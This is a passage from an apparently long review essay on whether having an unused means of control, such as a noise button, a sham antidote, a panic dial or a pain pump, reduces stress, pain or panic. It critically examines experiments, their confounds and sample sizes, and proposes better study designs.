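The experimenters' hopes could also have affected the result in the study by Klein and colleagues. One of the paper's first two authors ran each session. She explained the task, came back halfway through to change the slides, brought the snacks and called out the time during the puzzles. She would have known who had been told about the button, and a slightly warmer tone with those people might have been enough to keep them trying. The researchers spread the two experimenters evenly across the groups, which controls for differences between the two women but not for a hope they shared. Recorded instructions would help, as would a second experimenter who runs the puzzles without knowing which group anyone was in.

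### No modern replication

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a preregistered replication of the unpressed-button experiment, meaning one where researchers commit to their hypothesis and analysis before collecting data. There also appears to be no meta-analysis pooling studies of whether unused control reduces the aftereffects of noise. The nearest, *Noise Effects on Human Performance* (Szalma and Hancock, 2011), pooled studies of how noise affects thinking and movement, not of whether a button helps.

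Without either of these, it is hard to know how many failed attempts went unpublished. Gardner had an interesting explanation for his failures, which probably made them easier to publish. Another researcher who ran the experiment with 15 people per group and found no effect would have had little to write about.

Klein and colleagues noted that aftereffects were still understudied thirty years after their discovery. A new experiment would not be especially difficult. It would need about 64 people with a button and 64 without to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a benefit of half a standard deviation. That is roughly three times as many people as Klein and colleagues had.

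## Does an unused way out also help with shock, pain and panic?

If an unused way out relieves stress in general, it should help with more than noise. Researchers have also offered people control over electric shocks, the effects of caffeine, and air that makes them feel as if they are suffocating. Most of these experiments measured how people felt during the unpleasant event, when the noise button had made little difference, so relief at that stage would be a new finding.

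In several of these experiments, however, people used their control, so they did not test an unused option.

### Early experiments with shock

In 1968 the psychologist Kenneth Bowers asked people to set the strongest electric shock they would tolerate. Those who expected to be able to avoid the shocks accepted stronger ones than those who expected them to come at random. This doesn't show that the shocks hurt them less, because people who expect to avoid a shock have less reason to worry about its strength. They also expected to use their control, so Bowers was not testing the effect of unused control.

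Two years later, Norman Corah and Joseph Boffa ran a closer test. They exposed people to bursts of loud noise, varied whether people could choose to escape, and found that having the choice reduced discomfort. A person who chooses to stay leaves a way out unused, as people did with the noise button. But choosing is also an action, which Averill would have called decisional control, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of being able to leave from the benefit of deciding.

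James Geer, Gerald Davison and Robert Gatchel published a different experiment in the same year. They asked people to react to electric shocks as fast as they could, and told half of them that fast enough reactions would shorten the shocks. Everyone received the same shortened shocks, however fast they reacted. The people who believed they were shortening the shocks showed less arousal in their skin conductance. These participants tried to control every shock, so the experiment didn't test the effect of an unused way out, though people often cite it alongside the noise button.

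A year after their book, Glass, Singer and colleagues, including Sheldon Cohen, returned to perceived control, which people may or may not use, in *Perceived control of aversive stimulation and the reduction of stress responses* (1973).

Using a control can also bring other benefits. Müller (2011), in *Helplessness and perceived pain intensity*, gave 64 healthy young men 30 mildly painful shocks each. Half could press a button to choose when each shock came within a ten-second period. If they didn't press it, the shock came at the end of the period. For the other half, the experimenter gave each shock at a random moment within the same ten seconds.

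The men who chose when to receive the shock rated the pain at 32 out of 100 on average, compared with 48 for the others. They also felt less helpless, and their cortisol fell over the session while the other men's rose slightly. The button controlled only the timing of a shock and could not prevent or weaken it. But pressing it also made the shock predictable, which could explain the whole difference.

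### The dial that did nothing

A panic attack is sudden, intense fear, usually with physical symptoms such as a pounding heart. People with panic disorder have these attacks repeatedly and unexpectedly, and worry about having more. Breathing air with extra carbon dioxide often triggers an attack in these patients, so researchers can use it to study panic as it happens.

The best-known study of control over panic is *The influence of an illusion of control on panic attacks induced via inhalation of 5.5% carbon dioxide-enriched air* (Sanderson, Rapee and Barlow, 1989). Twenty patients with panic disorder breathed the enriched air for 15 minutes. Each had a dial attached to the chair and a light in front of them. The experimenters told them that turning the dial would reduce the carbon dioxide whenever the light was on. The light stayed on throughout for ten patients and never came on for the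 other ten. The dial had no effect, so all 20 breathed the same mixture.

Gregor (2009), who reviews this research in her dissertation, *Anxiety Sensitivity and Perceived Control Over Anxiety-Related Events*, adds that the experimenters encouraged patients to turn the dial only if absolutely necessary. She reports that 80% of the patients without control had a panic attack, compared with 20% of those who believed they had control. This second group also reported fewer and milder symptoms, less anxiety and fewer catastrophic thoughts, and found the experience less like their usual attacks.

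This difference is striking, but with ten patients in each group, it comes down to eight panic attacks against two. If the light made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 2% of the time. If one patient in each group had reacted the other way, the count would have been seven against three, and chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 18% of the time. The data are compatible with a true difference from about 16 to 80 percentage points. The other measures add less support than the same number of independent results would, because they all come from the same 20 people describing the same 15 minutes.

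Whether this was potential control depends on how many of the ten patients turned the dial. Neither Sanderson and colleagues' abstract nor Gregor gives a number. The instruction discouraged patients from using the dial. A patient who turned it anyway would have felt no relief and might well have panicked on finding that it did not work, so the low number of attacks is some reason to think that few patients tried. It is not a very strong reason, because many people with dummy keys in Meier and colleagues' experiment still believed that they had control.

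Both groups had the same equipment and heard the same explanation, which avoided one weakness of the original noise experiment but created another problem. The patients without control knew that there was a dial and that a light might come on to let them use it, but the light stayed off for the 15 minutes they spent struggling to breathe comfortably. Some of the difference between the groups may have come from the distress of waiting for help that never arrived, rather than from any comfort the dial gave the others. A third group that had never heard of the dial would have separated these two effects.

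### A dial that worked

Ten years later, another team tried a dial that actually reduced the carbon dioxide. In *Instructional Set and Physiological Response to CO2 Inhalation* (1999), 37 patients with panic disorder and 16 people without it watched one of three videos. One explained how to use the dial, another repeatedly assured them that the procedure was safe, and the third gave only standard information. They then breathed air with 5% carbon dioxide for 20 minutes and, after a break, air with 7% for another 20. Each turn of the dial would have lowered the concentration by a step, until the person was breathing ordinary air.

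The dial made no detectable difference to how many patients panicked at either concentration. None of the people without panic disorder panicked. The only clear benefit came from the reassuring video, which made people feel less breathless than standard information did, but only at the 5% concentration.

This study had three advantages over the earlier one. The people who judged whether a patient was panicking did not know which video the patient had seen, so their hopes for the dial could not influence the count. Because the instructions were on video, no experimenter could deliver them more warmly to one group. The dial also worked, so nobody who tried it would find that it was fake.

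It is also unclear how many patients used this dial, but the result counts against the idea that it helped whether they used it or not. Patients who turned it would have breathed less carbon dioxide, which should have reduced panic whatever they believed about control. If they left it alone, they had potential control and it did not protect them.

The study was still small, with about a dozen patients per video. It would probably have detected a difference as large as 80% versus 20%, but could easily have missed one half that size. The researchers calculated that they had only a 53% chance of detecting the effect they expected. They nevertheless concluded that panic from carbon dioxide is a robust biological effect that occurs regardless of reassurance or an illusion of control. Their null result casts doubt on the size of the 1989 effect, but the study was too small to show that beliefs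 about control have no effect.

The dial may also have failed because patients stopped thinking about it. In 1989 a light in front of patients constantly reminded them that they could reduce the gas. In 1999 patients learned about the dial from a video, then breathed ordinary air for 20 minutes before the first dose. The researchers checked that the reassuring video had made people feel reassured, but they report no such check that the dial had made people feel in control. If it did not, the experiment was not a fair test of perceived control.

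The 1989 result is still the better known of the two. In November 2025, *Disorder Relevant or Disorder Specific* cited it as evidence that an illusion of control eases panic symptoms.

### When people could stop the gas

Michael Zvolensky and colleagues then studied people without panic disorder. They used much stronger doses, 20% carbon dioxide, and varied whether people could stop the gas. Gregor describes three of these experiments. In the first, from 1998, 30 people with a strong fear of suffocation took part, and those who could not stop the gas became more anxious. A year later, another 30 people went through two rounds, and some gained or lost control in between. People who lacked control or had lost it were more anxious than those who had it or had just gained it.

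Neither experiment found a difference in the bodily measures, but the noise button in Klein and colleagues' study did seem to affect the body. The measures that control affects may depend on the stressor, or some of these differences may be chance results from small groups.

The largest of the three, in 2001, used a yoked design with 96 people and eight doses of gas. Control reduced anxiety only among people with high *anxiety sensitivity*, the fear of bodily sensations that come with anxiety, such as a racing heart. The yoking implies that people used their control, so this is evidence about stopping the gas rather than just being able to stop it.

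A general sense of control may matter less than control over the particular event. For her dissertation, Gregor gave 229 people questionnaires about how much control they thought they had over anxiety-related events, then exposed them to a procedure that brought on panicky sensations. Their answers did not predict how many panic symptoms they had, although anxiety sensitivity did. Findings about people who generally feel able to cope may not apply to people with a dial beside the chair.

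### The antidote that nobody took

The clearest test of potential control outside the noise experiments involved a pill. In *Effects of Anxiety Sensitivity and Perceived Control on Emotional Responding to Caffeine*, Telch, Silverman and Schmidt (1996) screened more than 7,000 students and chose 72 with either high or low anxiety sensitivity and no history of panic disorder. Each drank 450 milligrams of caffeine, about as much as in four cups of coffee, in an orange-flavoured drink, then sat or read quietly for 75 minutes while it took effect.

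Before the drink, the experimenter gave half of the participants a supposed antidote and a glass of water, which stayed beside them throughout. She told them the antidote would counteract the caffeine and asked them to try their hardest not to take it, but said they could if their discomfort became too great. The antidote was a sham and nobody took it, so it is comparable to the noise button with its wire cut.

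The comparison group heard that they could leave the study at any time, but that the effects of the caffeine would probably last for several hours either way. This helps in judging Gardner's idea that the right to leave gives people a sense of control, because leaving the room gets people away from noise but not from the effects of caffeine. The other group had a pill that they believed would end their discomfort.

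Among students with high anxiety sensitivity, those who had the antidote pill scored an average of 3.6 for panic symptoms, compared with 9.1 for those without it. The students with the pill also had fewer negative feelings. The difference in symptoms was about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large given that nobody took the pill. But scores varied widely in the group without it, so a few students with severe symptoms may have raised that group's average.

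Only three students had panic attacks, and two of them had the antidote beside them. Three attacks are too few to show whether the antidote helps or harms, but they don't support the idea that an unused remedy prevents panic. Students with the antidote rated their overall distress slightly lower, at 3.4 out of 10 against 4.0 without it, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance even in a test that counted only differences in the predicted direction.

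The evidence for Gregor's claim that only students with high anxiety sensitivity benefited is weaker than it sounds. Telch and colleagues tested whether the antidote helped these students more than the others, and the difference was not significant for symptoms (p = 0.08) or negative feelings (p = 0.12). Students with low sensitivity also had very few symptoms, with average scores of 1.6 and 1.7, so there was hardly anything for an antidote to relieve.

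A bigger problem is that the two groups received different information. One group learned that a safe medicine could end their discomfort, and the other that the discomfort would probably last for hours. The second message might worry someone who already fears a racing heart, even if they don't especially care about control. To isolate the effect of having the antidote, the experimenter could have told everyone how long caffeine's effects usually last and that doctors have an antidote, then left it with only half of them.

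Like the people in the noise experiments, these students knew that the experimenter hoped they would not use the way out. They might have been reluctant to report severe symptoms after refusing the antidote, because refusing it while feeling terrible would look a little foolish. Measurements of heart rate or skin conductance would have helped to rule this out, but the study relied on questionnaires.

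Some people with panic disorder carry a tranquilliser that they rarely or never take. The experiment gives some reason to think that having the pill could comfort them in the moment, but it cannot show whether carrying it makes them less afraid over the following months, because the students had their antidote for little more than an hour.

### Stop signals at the dentist and in the scanner

Dentists often agree with their patients on a signal, such as a raised hand, that means "stop". Patients in MRI scanners usually hold a rubber bulb that they can squeeze to call for help. Many people never use either, so both are real-life examples of potential control over discomfort that people would face anyway. Few controlled experiments have tested whether the signals help people who don't use them, and the evidence that they do still comes mainly from laboratory research on other stressors.

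Some differences make it risky to rely on this research. A noise button works by itself, but a raised hand works only if the dentist sees it and stops. Someone whose last dentist kept drilling may have little faith in the signal. A dentist who offers a signal may also work more gently, explain more or pause more often, and a patient helped by this might wrongly credit the signal.

A fair test would have to keep the dentist from knowing which patients had heard about the signal. The dentist could agree to stop whenever any patient raised a hand, while an assistant told only half the patients about this arrangement. Researchers would need to record how many patients raised a hand, since a pause in drilling could also bring relief. Leaving those patients out of the results would make the signal look more effective than it was, because they were probably the most distressed.

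### Which experiments tested an unused option?

Setting the experiments side by side shows how few of them tested control that people had and left alone.

| Study | Stressor | Did the control work? | Did people use it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowers | Electric shock | Not relevant, as people set their limit beforehand | They expected to | They accepted stronger shocks |
| Corah and Boffa | Loud noise | Yes | They chose whether to escape | Less discomfort |
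| Geer, Davison and Gatchel | Electric shock | No | Yes | Less arousal in skin conductance |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 5.5% carbon dioxide | No | Unknown | Fewer panic attacks and milder symptoms |
| *Instructional Set and Physiological Response to CO2 Inhalation* | 5% and 7% carbon dioxide | Yes | Unknown | No detectable difference in panic |
| Zvolensky and colleagues, three experiments | 20% carbon dioxide | Yes | Yes | Less anxiety, in 2001 only among people with high anxiety sensitivity |
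| Telch and colleagues | Caffeine | No | No | Fewer symptoms among students with high anxiety sensitivity, but no fewer panic attacks |
| Müller | Electric shock | Yes, but only over timing | Yes | Less pain, helplessness and cortisol |

Of the eight rows, only the caffeine antidote is a confirmed case of potential control. The two carbon dioxide dials would also count if the patients never used them, but only one appeared to prevent panic.

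## What does patient-controlled pain relief show?

After surgery, many hospital patients receive *patient-controlled analgesia* (PCA), a pump that lets them press a button for small, capped doses of a painkiller such as morphine. They feel slightly less pain than patients who rely on a nurse, but they use slightly more of the drug, contrary to the popular claim that having control reduces both. Although PCA is a popular example of the benefits of control, it is a poor test of control that people leave unused, because patients do press the button.

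### How the pump works

Before the patient takes over, a nurse has to bring the pain down. *Patient-Controlled Analgesia* (Grass, 2005) recommends 2 to 4 milligrams of morphine every five to ten minutes until the patient rates the pain at about 4 out of 10. From then on, each press of the button delivers a fixed dose, usually 1 or 2 milligrams, into a vein. The button then stops working for six to ten minutes (the lockout interval) so that patients can feel the effect of one dose before they take another. Some pumps also cap the total dose over one or four hours.

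In *Insufflation with Humidified and Heated Carbon Dioxide in Short-Term Laparoscopy*, a trial of keyhole surgery, patients could give themselves 1.5 milligrams of morphine once every ten minutes, up to 30 milligrams in four hours. A patient who took each dose as soon as it was available would get 9 milligrams an hour and reach the limit with the twentieth dose, a little over three hours after the first.

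Sleepiness is another safeguard. Before morphine slows a patient's breathing dangerously, it usually makes them too drowsy to press the button. This works only if nobody else presses it, and Grass lists presses by family members among the common errors.

During the lockout, the button is a dummy control, at least for a patient who has forgotten about the wait. According to *Acute Pain Management*, a handbook for clinicians, patients who were more anxious before surgery pressed the button more often, frequently during the lockout, and were less satisfied with PCA.

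The pump has a medical advantage unrelated to feeling in control. Grass describes experiments in which Austin and colleagues gave patients pethidine, a morphine-like opioid painkiller, in small steps and measured its concentration in their blood. Pain stayed severe until the concentration reached a threshold. A further rise of as little as 3 to 5% then reduced the pain dramatically, and beyond that, more of the drug brought no more relief. The threshold was fairly constant for each patient but varied a lot between patients.

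Doctors therefore have trouble choosing the right dose in advance. Age is a rough guide. In one study that Grass describes, patients in their twenties typically used 75 milligrams of morphine in the first 24 hours after abdominal surgery, while those in their sixties used 30. Injections into a muscle every few hours tend to take a patient well above the threshold and then let them fall below it. A patient with a button can stay close to the threshold by pressing it when the pain starts to return.

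### Slightly less pain, slightly more morphine

McNicol, Ferguson and Hudcova (2015) combined 49 randomised trials of surgical patients in *Patient controlled opioid analgesia versus non-patient controlled opioid analgesia for controlling postoperative pain*, written for Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical trials. In these trials, 1,725 patients had PCA and 1,687 received opioids in some other way, typically from a nurse when they needed them.

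Over the first 24 hours, patients with PCA rated their pain nine points lower on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 5 to 13). Over 48 hours the difference was ten points. The reviewers rated the evidence for the 24-hour result as moderate in quality, meaning that the true effect is probably close to the estimate. They rated the evidence for the 48-hour result as low in quality, meaning that the true effect may be substantially different from the estimate.

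Patients with PCA also used more opioid, equivalent to an extra 7 milligrams of morphine in the first 24 hours. The confidence interval runs from 1 to 13 milligrams, so the increase may be trivial, but the data don't support the idea that patients use less. Itching, a common side effect of opioids, affected 15% of patients with PCA and 8% of the others. In *Patient-controlled analgesia*, a chapter of a later edition of the clinicians' handbook, Halliwell adds that sedation, nausea and slowed breathing were about equally common in both groups. Both groups also stayed in hospital for the same length of time.

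The clearest advantage of PCA was in patient satisfaction, which was 81%, compared with 61% for the alternative. But patients in these trials usually know whether they have a button. Someone who likes the idea of having one may report more satisfaction, and perhaps less pain, even if the button doesn't change how much they hurt.

Earlier reviews did not find lower drug use either. According to McNicol and colleagues, a 1992 review by Ballantyne and colleagues found that patients strongly preferred PCA and had slightly less pain with it, but used the same amount of opioid. In 2001, Walder and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in pain and, according to Grass, no evidence of lower opioid use. The previous Cochrane review, *Patient controlled opioid analgesia versus conventional opioid analgesia for postoperative pain*, pooled 55 trials in 2006 and found that patients with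 PCA used more opioid.

More recent evidence has changed little. Halliwell points out that only four of the trials in the 2015 review date from after 2005, perhaps because PCA had become routine by then. The 2026 review *Patient-Controlled Analgesia in ICU* still described the evidence from surgical patients as variable in quality.

That review mentions a randomised trial in which patients with PCA received less opioid than patients given a nurse-controlled morphine infusion. However, the PCA patients took sufentanil under the tongue. Because the drug and route also differed between the groups, the trial cannot show the effect of control alone.

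### Where the claim of lower use may come from

The best-known evidence that patients use less pain medication when they control it themselves comes from cancer patients. Harlan Hill, Richard Chapman and their colleagues in Seattle studied bone marrow transplant patients, whose cancer treatment commonly causes pain in the mouth and digestive tract for two or three weeks.

Chapman described the trial in the Associated Press article *Cancer Patients Who Can Control Morphine Dosage Use Less*. Twenty-six patients had a button that gave them at most 1 milligram of morphine every ten minutes, while 32 had a continuous infusion, the standard treatment. Those with the button used only 53% as much morphine and stopped after about 13 days on average, compared with more than 17 for the others. They also used roughly 30% less per day, so stopping sooner explains only part of the difference.

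The headline is true of these patients, but it leaves out that the button was compared with a continuous infusion. An infusion delivers morphine whether or not the patient is in pain, so patients who switched to a button could take less than the staff had been giving. After surgery, PCA usually replaces injections into a muscle, which Grass says left at least half of patients with inadequate relief, so those patients had reason to take more. In both situations, the button may simply have let patients move towards the dose they wanted.

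The transplant patients did not have less pain, either. In *Patient-controlled analgesic administration* (1991), the Seattle team described the relief in the two groups as equal. *Patient-controlled analgesia versus continuous opioid infusion for the treatment of mucositis pain* (Foss and Lynch, 2018) summarises earlier research on such patients as showing less opioid use and shorter treatment but no reduction in pain scores. The popular claim therefore combines the lower pain of surgical patients, who used more of the drug, with the lower drug use of transplant patients, who had just as much pain.

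The transplant patients who controlled their own morphine got the same relief as those on the infusion from about half as much of the drug. Having control may have soothed them, or the infusion may often have taken patients above their threshold, where extra morphine does nothing for pain. The trial's results fit both explanations.

The 1991 study makes it harder to argue that control reduces the need for morphine. It compared two groups of transplant patients, both of which controlled their own treatment. One group had an ordinary PCA button, and the other could turn a continuous infusion up or down. The patients who could adjust the infusion had less pain but used more morphine, without a significant increase in side effects.

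### The button also changes the treatment

Patients with PCA use their control often. At 1 milligram per press, the typical doses that Grass reports would require 30 to 75 successful presses in the first 24 hours. By contrast, the participants in the noise experiment by Klein and colleagues never pressed their button.

Patients who press the button that often receive a different treatment from patients who rely on a nurse. In the Cochrane trials, patients who controlled their own doses got more of the drug, which could explain some or all of the nine-point difference in pain. They could also adjust the dose to their own pain threshold and take it before the pain became severe.

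Patients with a button also waited less for pain relief. Without one, a patient has to call a nurse, who must come, fetch the drug and inject it, and an injection into a muscle then takes time to work. Motamed (2022), in *Clinical Update on Patient-Controlled Analgesia for Acute Postoperative Pain*, lists removing this delay between pain and treatment among the advantages of patient-controlled analgesia.

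In several comparisons, patients with a button did no better than patients who received prompt, well-adjusted treatment from staff. If much of the benefit came from feeling in control, the patients with a button should have done better.

| What the comparison group received | Pain with PCA | Opioid use with PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Opioids as needed after surgery, mostly by injection into a muscle | Nine points lower over 24 hours | 7 milligrams more over 24 hours |
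| Pain relief from nurses after heart surgery | No clear difference at 24 hours, lower at 48 hours | More |
| Regular injections that staff often adjusted | About the same | – |
| Continuous infusion after a bone marrow transplant | About the same | 53% as much |

The heart surgery result comes from an analysis of ten trials with 666 patients. Halliwell suggests that the button made no clear difference in the first 24 hours because patients get more attention from nurses then. The patients with PCA still used about 7 milligrams more morphine in that time. The data are compatible with a small benefit from the button, a reduction in pain of up to about six points out of 100.

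The trial of regular injections involved 126 women who had had a hysterectomy. Grass reports that the injections gave pain relief comparable to that of PCA once staff adjusted them more often. *The Society for Pediatric Anesthesia recommendations for the use of opioids* cites a pooled analysis of trials in adults that found no advantage in pain relief for PCA over opioids that nurses gave intravenously. This comparison is fairer than one with injections into a muscle because both groups receive the drug by the same route.

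Trials in emergency departments are less consistent. Halliwell describes three that compared PCA with opioids that nurses injected into a vein. In one, with 86 patients, the two were equally effective. In the others, with 96 and 211 patients, PCA worked faster and relieved pain better. Nurses in emergency departments are often busy, so shorter waits could explain PCA's advantage, but so could a benefit from having control.

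Another trial that Grass describes varied how finely patients could control their dose. All 75 patients could take up to 10 milligrams of morphine an hour, in doses of 1 milligram every six minutes, 1.5 every nine or 2 every twelve. Patients with the smallest doses could request them twice as often as those with the largest. They pressed the button more often, but they had no less pain and used no less morphine. With about 25 patients in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but it provides no evidence that more opportunities to exercise control bring more relief.

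Fitting the dose to the pain doesn't explain everything patients do with the button. In a trial with 230 women, some had an automatic infusion of morphine as well as a button. If the women had pressed only to reach their threshold, those with the infusion should have pressed less. But Grass reports that they gave themselves as much morphine as the others and had no less pain. Perhaps they pressed when moving or coughing hurt, or simply because they had the button.

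Some patients with PCA hardly press the button. If they had less pain than patients who rely on a nurse, that would not show that potential control helped them. They may press rarely because their operation was minor or they tolerate pain well. Other patients hold back because morphine makes them sick or because they fear it, and the button may not comfort them at all.

### What patients valued about the button

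Taylor, Hall and Salmon (1996), in *Is patient-controlled analgesia controlled by the patient?*, interviewed 26 patients shortly after they had stopped using patient-controlled analgesia (PCA). Few described it as a way of gaining control over their pain relief, and in general they did not value it for this. This suggests that feeling in control is not the main attraction of PCA.

These patients valued having the button mostly because it spared them the awkwardness of telling a nurse that they were in pain or persuading her to treat it. But PCA could strain relations with nurses, since some patients and some nurses wanted the nurse to take responsibility for pain relief.

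The same team then gave 200 patients a questionnaire, described in Chumbley, Hall and Salmon (1998), *Patient-controlled analgesia*. When asked simple, general questions, patients said they were satisfied and that PCA gave them control over their pain. When asked more detailed questions, they reported side effects and fears that limited their use of it. According to Halliwell, about 20% worried about becoming addicted, 20% thought the machine could give them too much of the drug and 30% thought they could give themselves too much.

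The lockout and the cap exist to prevent overdoses, so many patients either did not know about them or did not trust them. The gap between the general and the detailed answers is also a reason to be cautious about the satisfaction figures in the Cochrane review. A patient may call PCA satisfactory, and even say it gives them control, but still be in pain because they are afraid to press the button.

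In *Why do patients feel positive about patient-controlled analgesia?*, Chumbley and colleagues (1999) studied 200 patients to find what distinguished those who felt extremely positive about PCA. Feeling in control was strongly associated with feeling positive, but it made no important difference once the researchers adjusted for how well PCA relieved the pain, whether patients worried about taking too much, and whether they felt "peculiar in the head".

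This does not quite show that control is unimportant, because if feeling in control reduces pain, adjusting for pain relief removes the benefit the researchers were looking for. The analysis also concerns patients' opinions of PCA, which may differ from its effect on pain. It does suggest that patients who feel in control but get poor relief are not especially pleased with PCA.

Other patients did mention control, at least when asked to imagine using PCA. *Patients' expectations of patient‐controlled analgesia* asked 80 people to list its advantages and disadvantages. They mentioned self-control and autonomy, but thought the main advantage was that nurses would spend less time giving medicine. They also worried about having less personal contact with nurses.

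How much patients benefit from PCA may depend on their general beliefs about control. Grass cites a study by Johnson and colleagues in which patients who attributed what happened to them to luck or to powerful people had more pain with PCA and liked it less than those who thought their own actions mattered. *Postoperative analgesia and patient satisfaction*, an editorial on similar findings, suggests that people who believe they control their own health may find it easier to use the pump effectively. They may therefore have less pain because they get better doses of morphine, rather than because believing in control reduces pain directly.

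### How to test the button itself

Researchers usually separate the effect of control from the effect of the treatment it brings by using a yoked design. Here, they would pair each patient who has a button with a second patient, who would receive a dose whenever the first one pressed. This would be unsafe, because the second patient could receive morphine while already too drowsy. It would also be a poor test, because patients have very different thresholds. The second patient's doses would fit their pain badly, so they would probably hurt more whether or not control matters.

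A better trial would start by giving everyone good pain relief. In a well-staffed recovery room, a nurse could ask each patient about their pain every ten minutes and offer a small dose of morphine to anyone who needed it. Researchers would then randomly assign patients to three groups. One would have only the nurse's visits. Another would also have a bell that brought the nurse at once with an extra dose, and the third would have a button that delivered the same dose. All three would have the same lockout and cap.

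If patients with the button used as much morphine as those with only the visits but had less pain, this would suggest that having control helped. Comparing the button with the bell would test the explanation from Taylor and colleagues' interviews. If patients value not having to ask, they should like the button better than the bell, even if the two relieve pain equally well.

Most patients would have little reason to press, but the researchers should record every press and keep the patients who pressed in the analysis. If patients with the button used noticeably more morphine, the drug could explain any difference in pain, and the trial would have the same weakness as the existing ones. Whoever collected the pain ratings should not know which group a patient was in. The researchers should also measure anxiety, because patients with well-controlled pain have little pain left for a button to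 relieve.

If pain ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the trial would need about 390 patients in each of its three groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point benefit. The total of nearly 1,200 is about a third as many patients as in all 49 Cochrane trials combined.

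## Why would a button that nobody presses relieve stress?

Unlike a pain pump, which delivers morphine, an unpressed button doesn't change the noise. Any benefit has to come from what people think about the noise, their own abilities or the experimenter.

Psychologists have proposed several explanations. The button may guarantee a limit on how bad the noise can get, or make the noise easier to predict. It may stop people from learning that nothing they do matters. It may turn the noise into something they have agreed to bear. Or it may not relieve stress at all, and people with a button may just behave as they think the experimenter hopes.

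Most of these explanations would account for Glass and Singer's finding that people with a button persisted longer after the noise. To tell them apart, we have to ask when the relief should come, who should feel it and what would take it away.

### A limit on how bad things can get

Miller's minimax hypothesis shares its name with a game theory strategy that minimizes the largest possible loss. In *Controllability and Human Stress*, Miller proposes that people who can end a noise believe their own response will end it and expect to be able to respond that way again. People without control have to rely on something less dependable, such as luck or the experimenter's kindness. Only people with control can therefore be confident that the noise will never get worse than they can stand.

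Suppose that a session of noise causes a discomfort of 4 out of 10 with probability 0.9, and 10 out of 10 with probability 0.1. The average discomfort is

0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6.

Now give the person a button, which they will press if the discomfort reaches 6. The average becomes

0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.2.

The button lowers average discomfort by only 9%, but it lowers the worst case by 40%, from 10 to 6. It should therefore help a lot if people's tension depends on the worst that could happen, but barely help if their tension depends on how bad they expect the noise to be on average. In nine sessions out of ten, discomfort stays at 4 with or without the button, so nobody presses it.

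In the experiment by Klein and colleagues, 20 people had a button and none of them pressed it. If each had had a 10% chance of needing it, there would have been only about a 12% chance that nobody would press it. The 10% figure is invented, and the real chance of needing the button was probably lower. Either the noise rarely became unbearable, or people held out because the experimenter had asked them to.

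An experimenter could test whether the worst case is what matters by comparing this button with a device that lowers the ordinary discomfort from 4 to about 3.56 but leaves the rare 10 unchanged. Average discomfort would be 4.2, the same as with the button. If minimax is right, the button should still calm people much more than the device.

A button should also help most at the start, when people don't know how bad the noise will get. Vantress (1976), in *The Effects of Control and Prediction of Aversive Stimuli*, reports that in early research Glass and Singer found smaller skin conductance reactions among people with control during the first few bursts, although everyone later adapted. This is only weak support for minimax, because people adapted so quickly that any explanation would predict little relief later on.

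Taken literally, the hypothesis implies that a button that works nine times out of ten gives no relief at all, because the worst case is still 10. That is hard to believe. It seems more likely that people give bad outcomes extra weight but still consider how probable they are. This version is more plausible but harder to test, because almost any amount of relief will fit some choice of weights.

It is also unclear why the limit has to come from the person's own action. Miller says people trust their own responses more than they trust outside causes. But suppose a timer cuts off the noise whenever it reaches 6, and people trust the timer completely. If the limit is what calms people, they should then be as calm as they would be with a button. If they are still calmer with the button, something else about control must be helping.

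Miller added a second premise, that unpleasant events hurt less when people are relaxed beforehand. She needed it because some evidence suggested that controllable events hurt less, and a limit on future danger doesn't explain that by itself. With this premise, relief should begin while people wait for the noise and continue once it starts.

### Is control just a way of predicting?

Rival theories propose that control may relieve stress only because it usually brings predictability. Someone who gets a warning before every shock, for example, knows they are safe when there has been no warning, and can relax.

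Outside the laboratory, people often have control without predictability, or the reverse. Koffman gives the example of a person with a cold, who can take medicine and rest but can't predict when they will recover. Prison inmates lead orderly, predictable lives but have little control over them.

People don't always want prediction for its own sake, though we would expect them to if prediction were what they wanted from control. Koffman describes one experiment in which most people chose longer or stronger shocks with a warning over shorter or weaker ones without, and another that found little or no preference. In a third experiment, by Averill, O'Brien and DeWitt, people could press a button to avoid a shock, and the button worked always, two thirds of the time, a third of the time or never. They could either listen for a warning or listen to music. When the button never worked, 65% preferred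 not to listen for the warning. More people listened for the warning when the button was more effective. So people seem to want a warning mainly when they can do something about the shock, which makes it hard to explain the value of control by the value of information.

Other experiments do suggest that prediction can replace control. Vantress describes two by Staub, Tursky and Schwartz in 1971, in which some people gave themselves electric shocks and their partners received the same shocks without any control over them. In the first, people with control tended to take a shock about every five seconds, so their partners could easily guess when the next would come. The two groups did not differ on any of four measures. In the second, the researchers varied the timing so that partners could not predict the shocks. People with control accepted stronger shocks than their partners did before calling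 them uncomfortable, and endured stronger ones. The researchers suggested that people need either prediction or control, and that each can make up for the lack of the other.

A 1969 experiment by Mayhew seems to support the view that control relieves stress only by making the stressor predictable. When a noise was unpredictable, people with a button that could end it proofread better afterwards and tolerated more frustration than people without one. When the noise was predictable, both groups did as well as people who had heard no noise, so there was no harm for the button to prevent. Researchers would need a stressor that still troubles people when they know it is coming to find out whether control adds anything to prediction.

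In 1972, Geer and Maisel used photographs of people who had died violently as a stressor. One group could end each photograph by pressing a button. Another group could not, but knew how long each photograph would last. Both groups heard a tone ten seconds before each photograph appeared. People with the button reacted less to both the photographs and the tone, as measured by skin conductance. Vantress points out that people in the other group had to judge the passing seconds for themselves, so they may have known less about the timing than the researchers intended. The people with the button also used it, so the experiment is evidence that control relieves stress more than prediction alone, but it doesn't show whether unused control has the same effect.

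Researchers have also tried to create control without prediction. *Isolating the Effects of Control, Choice, and Prediction* (Langlois, Cramer and Mohagen, 2002) compares this to ordering from a menu in a language one can't read. The choice determines the meal, but the diner doesn't know what will arrive. In the paper's first experiment, 63 students faced either 2 or 20 minutes of dull proofreading. Some chose between two sealed envelopes they knew contained different times. Others chose between envelopes they knew contained the same time, or watched the experimenter toss a coin.

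Students whose choice made a difference felt more in control and more responsible, even though they didn't know which time they had picked. A choice that made no difference did not increase students' sense of control. But none of the groups felt less helpless than the others. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this was because nobody could predict their time. Another possible reason, based on minimax, is that choosing blindly between 2 and 20 minutes does nothing to rule out the 20. On either explanation, feeling that one's choice matters is not enough to reduce helplessness. However, the experiment measured feelings of control and helplessness, not stress.

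### The Manitoba experiment

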